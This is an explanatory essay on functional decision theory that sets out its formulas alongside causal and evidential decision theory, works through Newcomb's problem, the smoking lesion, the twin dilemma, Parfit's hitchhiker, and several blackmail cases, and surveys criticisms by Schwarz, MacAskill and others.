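# Objections to functional decision theory, and the replies

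## What does functional decision theory say?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that works on the safety of advanced AI. They offered FDT as an alternative to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two theories that have divided philosophers since the 1970s.

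Under all three theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. For each option, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the largest total. The theories differ in which probabilities she should use. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theorists judge it by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. A functional decision theorist regards her choice as the output of a decision procedure. She picks the output that would lead to the best results wherever that output matters, which includes her own act and may include somebody's prediction of it.

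For most everyday choices the three theories give the same advice, because what correlates with an act is usually an effect of it. They can differ when something correlates with a choice without being its effect. Philosophers call such cases Newcomblike, after Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, and nearly the whole argument about FDT is about them. Critics say that FDT tells people to accept losses they can foresee, that its defenders beg the question when they claim that its followers do better, and that it depends on suppositions nobody knows how to evaluate.

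### Newcomb's problem and three formulas

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions were 99% accurate has already filled box B or left it empty, and gone. She put the million in if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

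Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, begin with a formula that all sides can accept. For an agent who has observed x, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the value she puts on o. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario in which she does a. The hooked arrow means something different in each theory.

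For an evidential decision theorist the arrow is ordinary conditional probability. With V for the utility of the outcome and E for expectation, the rule is

EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

The agent considers what she would expect if she learned that she had done a. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she would be 99% confident that box B was full, so her expected payoff would be 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (The paper gives $999,000, which is an error.) If she learned that she had two-boxed, she would be 99% confident that box B was empty, so her expected payoff would be 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So she takes one box.

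Causal decision theorists read the arrow as an intervention, and Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's way of writing this:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The agent's model of the world now includes a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To work out do(ACT = one box), she sets the variable ACT to one box, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, so box B is not downstream of her act, and the probability p that it is full stays the same whatever she does. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes both boxes whatever the value of p. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the CDT agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

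FDT keeps Pearl's operator and applies it somewhere else:

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities she held before she observed x, and G is her graph. The variable she sets by hand is the output of the function she is computing, given her model and her observation. This requires a new kind of arrow in her graph, from the outputs of functions to whatever in the world depends on them. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from her decision function to her act and another to the predictor's forecast. When she sets the output to "one box", both change together, box B is full with probability 0.99, and the option is worth $990,000. When she sets it to "two boxes", box B is full with probability 0.01 and the option is worth only $11,000, so she one-boxes.

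The FDT agent's numbers here are the same as the EDT agent's, but the theories differ in which correlations they count. An EDT agent counts all of them, a CDT agent counts only those that her act causes, and an FDT agent counts only those that run through her decision function.

A natural objection is that an FDT agent who knows her own habits will be almost sure that box B is full, so she might as well take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function giving a different output, and in that scenario the predictor foresaw it and the box is probably empty. She thinks it a mistake to imagine a different act while holding fixed an accurate prediction of it, but she doesn't believe in signals that travel back in time. For the same reason, they aren't persuaded by the argument that two-boxing "dominates", meaning that it does better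 whatever the box contains. Causal theorists imagine alternatives by holding the contents fixed, so Yudkowsky and Soares think the dominance argument restates CDT and gives it no independent support.

The FDT formula is odd in that the agent's model contains a variable whose name refers to that same model. Yudkowsky and Soares call this self-reference harmless because the agent can have a variable for her function's output without yet knowing its value, and because a standard theorem of computability theory shows how to build structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

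### Dependence through a shared function

The new arrows in the graph stand for a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. This would be true even if one of them had been built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently.

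Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays would write something different if the display were different, so her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors don't depend on each other, because the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one were green. An error-prone predictor, or an agent who sometimes acts at random, weakens the dependence without removing it, which is why the expected utility calculation uses the 99% figure.

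Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (24th Amsterdam Colloquium) shows how close FDT is to CDT. In both theories, an agent considers what would be true under a supposition. In CDT she supposes that she chooses a, and in FDT she supposes that her decision algorithm ranks a highest. But mathematics determines what a function returns for a given input, so supposing that it returned something else means supposing something impossible. Conditionals with impossible suppositions are called counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with them. Their formula takes the graph as given and leaves open how an agent would obtain it.

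### Four more cases

In the *smoking lesion*, smoking is correlated with a deadly cancer only because an arterial lesion causes both. The lesion makes people love smoking and gives them the cancer 99% of the time, while people without it get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000, and she can't tell whether she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because smoking doesn't cause the cancer. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion doesn't model her or compute what she computes, so her graph has no arrow from her decision function to the cancer.

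To fit the case into their formula, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion determines which of two sets of preferences the agent has, and so which of two decision functions she runs. She doesn't know which she runs. If p is the probability she assigns to having the lesion, then the function with the preference for smoking controls her act with probability p, and its expected utility for smoking is higher than for not smoking by exactly p × $1,000.

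Many philosophers have held that anyone who one-boxes must also refrain from smoking, because in both cases something in the past fixes the million and the agent then decides about a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with an argument that Yudkowsky published in 2010. Suppose a CDT agent is offered two binding contracts, one to one-box, which takes effect before the predictor makes her forecast, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, but would reject the second because it would do nothing for the agent's health. So even by the CDT agent's own standards, the two cases differ in a way that is relevant to choice.

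Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the smoking lesion, though. They call it badly confused and advise philosophers to drop it. Defenders of EDT usually answer it with the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more about her arteries from lighting up. Some versions of EDT that use this reasoning recommend smoking, and also two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's main case against EDT is instead one in which a truthful extortionist arranges matters so that paying her is evidence that her victim's house has no termites.

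The *twin prisoner's dilemma* puts an agent and her exact psychological twin in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because her choice can't influence the twin's and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. EDT and FDT agents both cooperate. The EDT agent does so because her cooperation would be evidence that her twin cooperates too, and the FDT agent because the same function determines both choices. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin in the predictor's place.

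*Transparent Newcomb*, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, makes box B transparent as well. The predictor fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave box A behind. If the agent does see both full, CDT and EDT agree that she should take both, since that yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000. She considers each possible output of her decision function for the case where box B is full and works out what follows. If the output is "one box", she gets the million with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and she finds box B empty, where she presumably takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so her expected payoff is $990,010. If the output is "both boxes", she gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and most likely $1,000 otherwise, for an expected payoff of $11,000. When she considers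 taking both, she therefore imagines a scenario in which box B is probably empty, even though she can see that it is full.

*Parfit's hitchhiker* has the same structure but a more sympathetic story. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, though the driver cannot enforce payment. Being left behind would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once safe in the city, a CDT or EDT agent would have nothing more to gain by paying, and so would refuse. Neither can honestly promise beforehand to pay, so the driver leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so she gets the lift. Many people who would take both transparent boxes feel that the hitchhiker ought to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two choices equivalent and attribute the different reactions to framing. The hitchhiker owes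 the driver her life, so people may be responding to a moral intuition about gratitude, which is not part of a theory of rational choice.

| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take one box | take one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | take both boxes | take both boxes | take one box |
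| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | refuse to pay | refuse to pay | pay |

### Two ingredients

In the last two cases in the table, FDT's answer depends on how the agent treats what she sees, as well as on the shared function. An agent could accept that a good predictor's forecast depends on the same function as her own choice, but still update on what she sees in the usual way. When she sees that box B is full, she discards every scenario in which it is empty. In the scenarios that remain, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, and the shared function doesn't change that. An FDT agent one-boxes because she still considers the scenarios in which box B is empty.

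A CDT agent who observes x conditions her probabilities on x. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, an FDT agent instead keeps the probabilities she had before the observation and changes which variable she sets by hand. That variable is FDT(P, G, full) if she sees that box B is full, and FDT(P, G, empty) if she sees that it is empty. She learns from the observation which branch of her decision function she is deciding, and she then judges that branch by how it does across all the situations her prior allows, including those she can see she isn't in.

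The agent also needs the shared function, because choosing by the prior is not enough on its own. An agent who ignored the sight of the full box, but considered only what her choice could cause, would treat the box's contents as settled before she chose and would still take both boxes.

A person can accept FDT's claim that choices depend on each other through a shared function but reject its policy of choosing by the prior, or the reverse. Somebody may agree that her choice and her twin's depend on one function, and still think it irrational to leave behind $1,000 that she can see. She objects to choosing by the prior, as do critics who complain that FDT agents defy blackmailers who have already made their threats and take boxes with bombs in them. Somebody else may accept those verdicts but doubt that there is any answer to what would follow if a function had a different output, or any fact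 about which function a brain computes. That doubt concerns dependence through a shared function, and it would apply to FDT even in the original Newcomb problem, where the agent sees nothing to update on. Kocurek similarly divides the theory's problems into counterintuitive verdicts and reliance on counterpossibles, and discusses only the counterpossibles.

### Policies, and the older theories

The formula above picks an act for the observation the agent has made. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses among policies, which are rules that assign an act to each observation the agent might make. The agent chooses the best policy and then applies it to what she observes. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some dilemmas with several agents, so they leave this version out to keep the exposition simple.

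In Transparent Newcomb, an agent who evaluates only her act in front of a full box has to take as given what she would do in front of an empty one. An agent who chooses a policy decides both together. This makes no difference here, because one-boxing at a full box and taking both otherwise is still worth $990,010, and taking both regardless is still worth $11,000. But when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another, an agent who revises one act at a time can get stuck with a combination of responses that is worse than another available policy.

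Choosing a policy by the prior is the mark of updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories that began with a 2009 post by Wei Dai on the web forum Less Wrong. In the notation used so far its rule can be written

UDT: choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(π ↪ o) · U(o)

The agent ranks policies without using her observations. She uses them only afterwards, to look up the act that the top-ranked policy assigns to what she has seen. Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky published in 2010, had already required the agent to choose as if she were settling the output of the abstract computation she runs.

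In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. They say the version they favour differs from their printed formula in further ways, and refer the reader to Dai for details. The objection that UDT does not discard possibilities the agent has seen to be false therefore generally applies to FDT as well. But an objection that depends on the agent choosing one act at a time may apply to the printed formula and not to the version they favour.

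### Reception among philosophers

Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later made his report public. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he explains that the paper had already gone through one round of revisions when it reached him. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz calls several of FDT's recommendations "insane", but he says this was not a reason to reject the paper, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads. He thought it made a significant point but fell short in its clarity, its use of the existing literature and the coherence of its arguments. He denies that Yudkowsky and Soares's standing outside academia played a part in the rejection, and notes that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than one submission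 in twenty.

Some of Schwarz's complaints concern what the theory says. He found that the paper shifts between two questions: what would happen if the agent took one box, and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. If an ordinary box is empty, then by the normal rules of English, a person who took it would get an empty box. FDT can't rest on denying that, so Schwarz advised dropping the claims about what would happen if the agent took a box and stating the theory purely as a supposition about what FDT outputs. That is good advice for anyone reading the formulas, and the formula containing FDT(P, G, x) already follows it.

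Schwarz also objected that the paper treats CDT and EDT as known failures. He knows of no case where he would agree that CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong, and he suspects that Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, would say the same of EDT. If so, the table of verdicts above can't rank the theories in a way everyone accepts, because the right answers are also in dispute. Schwarz would also have liked the paper to discuss two close relatives of FDT, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*.

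The *Journal of Philosophy* did publish a companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which makes the case for FDT. It is a revised version of a paper that Levinstein and Soares presented at a workshop in 2017. The workshop abstract said that CDT and EDT both face "fatal counterexamples", but the journal version omits the word "fatal".

The new counterexample to CDT doesn't depend on intuitions about Newcomb's problem. In the workshop version, Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and plans to meet her there. She can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or climb Mount Olympus. In either city, dying is worth nothing to her and surviving is worth $1,000. On Olympus, dying comes with a conversation with the gods and is worth $500 after accounting for the climb, while surviving is worth −$1. CDT holds Death's location fixed, and wherever Death has gone,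 either city would have been better for her than the mountain. So a CDT agent never climbs, and she dies in one of the cities with nothing. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets the $500. An EDT agent also climbs, so the case counts against CDT but doesn't favour FDT over EDT.

FDT has gained few visible converts since its publication in a leading journal. Before the journal paper came out, William MacAskill observed in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that many people in the "rationality community", the circle around Less Wrong, took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public. MacAskill says he is not much of a decision theorist himself. Academic discussion has grown since then. Kocurek, for example, describes himself as a causal decision theorist and grants FDT's verdicts only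 for the sake of argument, but tries to repair its account of counterpossibles on its defenders' behalf.

Neither of them gives the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT. Online claims that it is zero, or small enough to count on one hand, rest on personal impressions, not a survey. Authorship isn't a reliable guide to the number either, since a philosopher can help state and defend a theory without accepting it.

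## Is it rational to refuse a blackmailer who has already made the threat?

Schwarz calls several of functional decision theory's recommendations insane, including its advice to refuse a blackmailer. He introduces the case with what he describes as standard lore in decision theory, that some people would be better off if they were irrational. Suppose a blackmailer has found out about a woman's indiscretion. If she refuses to pay and exposes him, her own secret comes out too and both of them suffer, so she does better to pay. He can work this out, which gives him a reason to blackmail her. If he knew she would expose him even if her own secret came out, he would leave her alone. On the standard view, refusing is irrational, even though she would gain from a reputation for that sort of irrationality. Functional decision theorists think refusing is rational.

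Schwarz then takes an extreme case, in which the secret would ruin the victim and a single payment of $1 would keep it quiet. He thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because if she were the kind of person who refuses, she would probably never have received the threat. Schwarz replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table," and he can't see how FDT's reason is relevant to somebody who has already received the threat.

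Schwarz later added two clarifications. The first is that the blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably but not infallibly, so even someone who follows FDT may face a threat. Without this, a defender could say that the case never arises, as a commenter on Schwarz's post did in January 2019. The commenter argued that if the blackmailer never errs and never threatens people who would refuse, then anyone who receives a threat can infer that she isn't going to follow FDT. Schwarz replied that he had always meant the fallible version.

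The second clarification is that the agent is rationally certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't send a signal to future blackmailers. CDT agents can have good reason to refuse when doing so would deter others, because the deterrence is an effect of the act. They can also refuse out of pride, if they would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit to him. Schwarz's agent has neither reason, and by refusing she would give up everything that keeping the secret protects to save $1.

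Schwarz concedes that this is "not much of an objection". He thinks it would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. He doubts that either side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

### How reliable must the blackmailer be?

In October 2022 a commenter named James told Schwarz that Schwarz had got FDT's advice wrong. James argued that an FDT agent facing a fallible blackmailer will pay if the demand is small enough, and that FDT gives an exact threshold. Schwarz replied that FDT could still say not to pay the $1 even if the blackmailer is highly but imperfectly reliable. A short calculation shows that they are both right.

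Let c be the cost of paying and R the cost of exposure. The blackmailer makes the threat if and only if he predicts that the agent will pay, and his prediction is correct with probability q, whichever way she would respond. An FDT agent compares two outputs of her decision function for the case in which she receives a threat:

- If the output is "pay", he predicts this with probability q and threatens her, and she loses c. Her expected loss is q × c.
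- If the output is "refuse", he wrongly predicts payment with probability 1 − q and threatens her, and she loses R. Her expected loss is (1 − q) × R.

She refuses only when the second loss is smaller than the first, which means

R/c < q/(1 − q)

If the blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure would cost $1,000,000, R/c is 1,000 and q has to exceed about 0.999. If he demands $1, as in Schwarz's case, and we again assume that exposure would cost $1,000,000, q has to exceed about 0.999999, so he can make at most about one mistake in a million predictions. A blackmailer who is right 99% of the time meets the condition only if exposure costs less than 99 times what he demands.

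So FDT agrees with Schwarz that the victim should pay $1 to keep a ruinous secret if the blackmailer has only ordinary human powers of prediction. Readers who find it obvious that she should pay may be imagining a blackmailer like this, in which case their intuition is not evidence against FDT. FDT and Schwarz disagree only if the blackmailer predicts people better than anyone ever has, and intuitions about such a being may be less trustworthy.

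The disagreement remains, though. If q is 0.9999, the demand is $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000, agents who would pay lose an average of $999.90 and agents who would refuse lose $100. Out of 10,000 agents who would refuse, about one receives a threat, and she loses $1,000,000 when she could have paid $1,000 instead. Yudkowsky and Soares judge her choice by the average result for all 10,000, while Schwarz judges it by her own result. Once threatened, CDT and EDT agents compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, so they pay however accurate the blackmailer is.

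Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version called *mechanical blackmail*, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein had described in 2015. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running, so he can't be bluffing. He doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, though both would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens her.

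In Yudkowsky and Soares's version with an imperfect blackmailer, he always threatens agents who would pay, and with probability e he also mistakenly threatens an agent who would refuse. Paying costs c ($1,000) for certain and refusing costs e × R on average, where R is $1,000,000, so an FDT agent refuses when e is below c/R, or 0.1%. If e is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so she refuses even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. (The paper adds that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, which seems to be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.) The same threshold applies to the blackmailer James had in mind, who sometimes threatens people without predicting anything.

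Schwarz noticed that, oddly, refusing gets its good score under this method from scenarios in which the FDT agent doesn't refuse anything. When she supposes that her function outputs "refuse", she mostly imagines situations in which nobody has threatened her. This is one reason he advises stating the theory as a supposition about what FDT outputs. The same scoring means that an agent holding the letter has to turn down an act that would save her, because the output "pay" does badly in situations that she knows aren't hers.

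Some of the appeal of refusing may come from a dislike of blackmailers. A commenter who signed as D suggested a case without one, which Schwarz restated in May 2020. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, though she has no way to make him pay. She convinces him that before giving him the money, she worked out that FDT would tell him to hand over $9 if she later asked for it, and that this amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he gives her the $9, because ending up with $11 is better than ending up with $10. Fred is following the same rule as the FDT agent who refuses the blackmailer, but he can't be admired for standing up to a bully.

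### A letter about termites

*XOR blackmail*, the case of the extortionist and the termites, comes from Soares and Fallenstein. Yudkowsky and Soares use it against EDT, as do Soares and Levinstein. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. She doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out and drafts a letter to her. According to the letter, he has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

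- The rumour is false, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The rumour is true, and she will not pay him on receiving the letter.

He then predicts what the agent would do and sends the letter only if the condition holds. For simplicity, Yudkowsky and Soares assume he never errs. The agent receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

An EDT agent pays. Once she has the letter, she would expect to lose only $1,000 if she paid, because she would then be certain that her house has no termites, but $1,000,000 if she refused, because she would then be certain that it does. Anyone who knows she reasons like this can take money from her by sending carefully worded good news. The tickle defence, which answers the smoking lesion objection to EDT, doesn't help her. However well she knows herself, and even if she is almost sure she will pay, the letter and a refusal would together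 prove that her house has termites.

A CDT agent refuses because paying can't change whether she already has termites, so she would only lose $1,000. An FDT agent also refuses, because her decision procedure's output affects whether she gets a letter and what she does with it, but not whether she has termites. If p is the prior probability of termites, an agent who would pay on getting the letter loses p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, and an agent who would refuse loses p × $1,000,000. Refusing is therefore better by (1 − p) × $1,000.

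Suppose the house has termites, and both agents receive the letter and refuse to pay. They would disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent would say that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. But then the letter would have been false, although by assumption the predictor never errs. The FDT agent would say that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter.

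It isn't clear that EDT's way of weighing evidence is at fault. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, an essay posted on Less Wrong in July 2026, argues that the problem is updating. Suppose an EDT agent chooses a policy using her prior, before she takes the letter into account. She asks what she would expect if she learned that she is someone who pays when such letters arrive. As long as her prior contains no other link between paying and termites, learning this gives her no evidence about whether her house has termites. She will therefore make the same calculation as the FDT agent and refuse to pay.

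This is a good defence of EDT, but it doesn't show that updating was the mistake, because CDT agents also update on the letter and they refuse to pay. An agent pays the $1,000 only if she both updates on the letter and counts correlations the way EDT does.

| Theory | Blackmail by a near-perfect predictor | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | pay | refuse |
| EDT | pay | pay |
| EDT, choosing a policy by the prior | refuse | refuse |
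| FDT | refuse | refuse |

XOR blackmail also doesn't support refusing in Schwarz's case, despite its name. The predictor who sends the letter makes no threat, and the agent can't save her house by paying him, whereas paying the blackmailer in Schwarz's case does keep the secret.

### Could the person who receives the threat be merely hypothetical?

In 2019 a Less Wrong user called dxu tried to explain why it matters how the agent came to be in her situation. In some decision problems, dxu wrote, the outcome depends on something that never happens. For example, a bank may turn down a loan because it expects the borrower to default, and the default never happens because the loan is never made. In the same way, a blackmailer deciding whether to make a threat has to consider how his victim would respond, even if he never makes it. So a description of somebody who has just received a threat may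 describe a real person, or only the hypothetical person whose response the blackmailer is considering.

According to dxu, the victim's decision determines whether she is real or hypothetical. If she pays, she is almost certainly real, because a blackmailer who foresees payment makes the threat. If she refuses, she is very probably hypothetical, and her refusal is why the real person never receives a threat.

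A reader pointed Schwarz to the comment in May 2020. Schwarz replied that dxu had misread his post. He was sure that he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu meant, but he didn't agree that it was relevant to rational choice, and he found no argument in the comment that it was.

dxu's suggestion is literally true in one kind of case. If the blackmailer makes his predictions by running a detailed, conscious simulation of his victim, someone who seems to have received a threat can reasonably wonder whether she is the simulation. But that doubt alone isn't enough to justify FDT's answer, which is to refuse. Suppose she gives even odds to being the simulation, cares only about what happens to the real person, and thinks about causes in the usual way. If she is the simulation, refusing saves the real person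 $1,000, assuming the real person would have paid. If she is the real person, refusing costs her an extra $999,000, so on balance she should pay. And a blackmailer who predicts people from their habits or body language needn't create a conscious simulation at all.

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* sets simulations aside for a similar reason. FDT is meant to change what people do even when the predictor is poor, say right 60% of the time, and such a predictor presumably isn't simulating anyone in detail. (By the formula above, FDT tells an agent to refuse a predictor like that only if exposure would cost her less than one and a half times the demand.) The essayist also considers a weaker version of dxu's idea, in which the predictor's head contains the agent's simple decision function but not her full self. To get FDT's answer from this, she would have to give no weight to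 the fact that she is having experiences, since any weight would push her towards paying more often than FDT recommends. The essayist thinks it is obviously wrong to give that fact no weight, and hardly anyone in the debate wants to defend doing so.

### Does refusing depend on metaphysics?

In the essay's example, a near-perfect predictor called Omega threatens to publish something embarrassing unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat leaves him slightly worse off, and he wouldn't have made it unless he had predicted that she would pay. Almost everyone agrees that, given the chance beforehand, she should turn herself into someone who refuses. The dispute is about victims who never had that chance, such as the essay's hypothetical AI that receives a threat the moment it comes into existence, before it can modify itself or precommit. According to FDT, the AI should refuse. Defenders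 usually say that agents who refuse get more utility because blackmailers leave them alone. That is a reason to build such an agent, but not clearly a reason for an agent already facing a threat to refuse.

The essayist thinks that refusing makes sense in this case only on one of three claims about reality:

- Other branches of reality exist, and by refusing, the agent brings it about that blackmailers leave her alone there.
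- There is only one reality, and her refusal reaches back and changes whether the threat occurred, or makes the situation she seems to be in impossible.
- She may be the abstract computation that her brain carries out, in which case what she decides also settles what the predictor does.

The essayist is sympathetic to all three and believes that something like them is true, but complains that defenders of FDT leave them unstated.

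None of the three directly implies refusal. If other branches exist and q is 0.9999, the agent who refuses loses an extra $999,000 so that about 10,000 versions of her can avoid paying $1,000 each. That is a good trade if she cares about all of them equally, but if she cares only about her own branch, she should still pay.

The claim about changing the past fits badly with Schwarz's fallible blackmailer. The agent can refuse even though he has already made the threat, and her refusal would only mean that he predicted wrongly. At most, she can think that refusing has some probability of making her situation impossible, and she then has to explain why she should think that about a letter she can see.

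The idea that the agent is a computation comes closest to the original theory. The essay quotes Scott Garrabrant, who has worked at MIRI, as saying that he mostly reads Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as an attempt to get decision theorists to think "I am an algorithm" instead of "I am a physical object". The arrows in the paper's graphs also suggest this view. But an agent who accepts it still has to decide whose losses to count. An algorithm that has received the input "threat" could reasonably care most about the body that will suffer for its answer.

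Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they need any of this, writing in their conclusion that an agent can follow FDT without adopting any particular doctrine about free will, possible worlds or what she "really" can do. They also anticipate the charge that FDT agents are deluded because they act as if they controlled mathematical functions and past events. They answer that a CDT agent in a deterministic world is no better off, since she too can perform only one act and chooses by imagining herself doing others. On their view, thinking that one controls the output of one's decision function is no more deluded than thinking that one controls one's act.

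The essayist accepts that every decision theory considers situations that won't come about, but sees an important difference. A CDT agent can make any of the acts she imagines actual by choosing it. Only an FDT agent has to imagine that she could make her present situation impossible. This seems right, and it explains why the appeal to determinism doesn't satisfy people who share Schwarz's reaction. They accept imagining acts that won't occur, but object to letting situations the agent can see she isn't in outweigh the one she is in.

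Soares has partly conceded the point. The essay quotes his notes on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In them, Soares agrees that calling his position metaphysically wrong would be a valid objection. He doesn't consider it valid to object that FDT passes up guaranteed payoffs by telling agents to turn down the better of two certain outcomes.

Still, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* overstates its case. One commenter replied that a person can hold ordinary views about what exists and still judge an act by whether it belongs to the strategy that wins most. The essayist asked in what sense refusing wins for an AI that faces a threat as soon as it exists, since refusing leaves it worse off. The commenter answered that refusing comes out best when the AI models how Omega reasons about its strategy, and that the AI can use this model without believing that the imagined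 situations are real.

This position is coherent. The agent takes it as a basic rule that she should act on the policy that looked best by her prior, just as others take it as basic that she should do what is best given everything she knows. But a basic rule gives no reason to anyone who doesn't already accept it, so we still have the two judgements Schwarz described and no neutral premises to decide between them. A metaphysical claim might at least give people a reason to change sides, if they could be persuaded to believe it.

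Another commenter argued that refusal is as ordinary as following an equilibrium strategy in poker. Such a strategy may require a player to fold with a certain probability, so she rolls dice and folds if they come up that way, even when raising would have won her more on average. Nobody thinks this needs a metaphysical justification. The essayist replied that poker players usually play many hands and can commit themselves in advance. A simpler objection is that, in equilibrium, a player randomises only between moves that have the same expected payoff against her opponent's strategy, so she loses nothing on average by following the dice. By contrast, an FDT agent who refuses to pay $1,000 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000 knows that she is choosing the worse result.

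Wei Dai, whose 2009 post began the work on UDT, replied to the essay that he had been explicit about his assumptions from the start. The decision-maker in his post is a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. He suggested assuming by default that all mathematical structures exist physically, a hypothesis the physicist Max Tegmark calls the Level 4 multiverse. Dai agreed that FDT's presentation plays down these assumptions, and said he couldn't recall noticing this when Yudkowsky and Soares asked him to review a draft. He also knew of no strong argument for preferring FDT to UDT, and thought FDT was more prominent mainly because it appeared in an academic paper and Yudkowsky preferred it.

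Dai's original post also offers a justification for refusal that isn't among the essayist's three. He allowed that an agent might simply have preferences about mathematical structures, whether or not they physically exist. An agent who cares how her counterparts fare in situations that never arise has a reason to refuse, even if those counterparts aren't real. In a footnote, the essayist dismisses a similar idea as a formal trick, arguing that nobody would care about something they didn't at some level believe to be real. That guess about human psychology may well be accurate, but it doesn't rule out agents with such preferences. This justification doesn't apply to Schwarz's victim, who wants only to avoid her own ruin.

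Dai sees a further difficulty for anyone who relies on other worlds. If all possible worlds exist, it makes sense for an agent to consider even those her observations rule out, because they are as real as hers. But it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds also exist, such as those where a piece of arithmetic comes out differently. So an FDT agent who says she is refusing for the sake of other branches can point to branches where the blackmailer correctly predicted her refusal and left her alone, but not to one where the function she is running, given the same input, told her to pay.

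## Should you take a box that you can see holds a bomb?

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT is *Bomb*, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. It resembles Schwarz's blackmail case, but it has no blackmailer and the agent has no reputation to protect.

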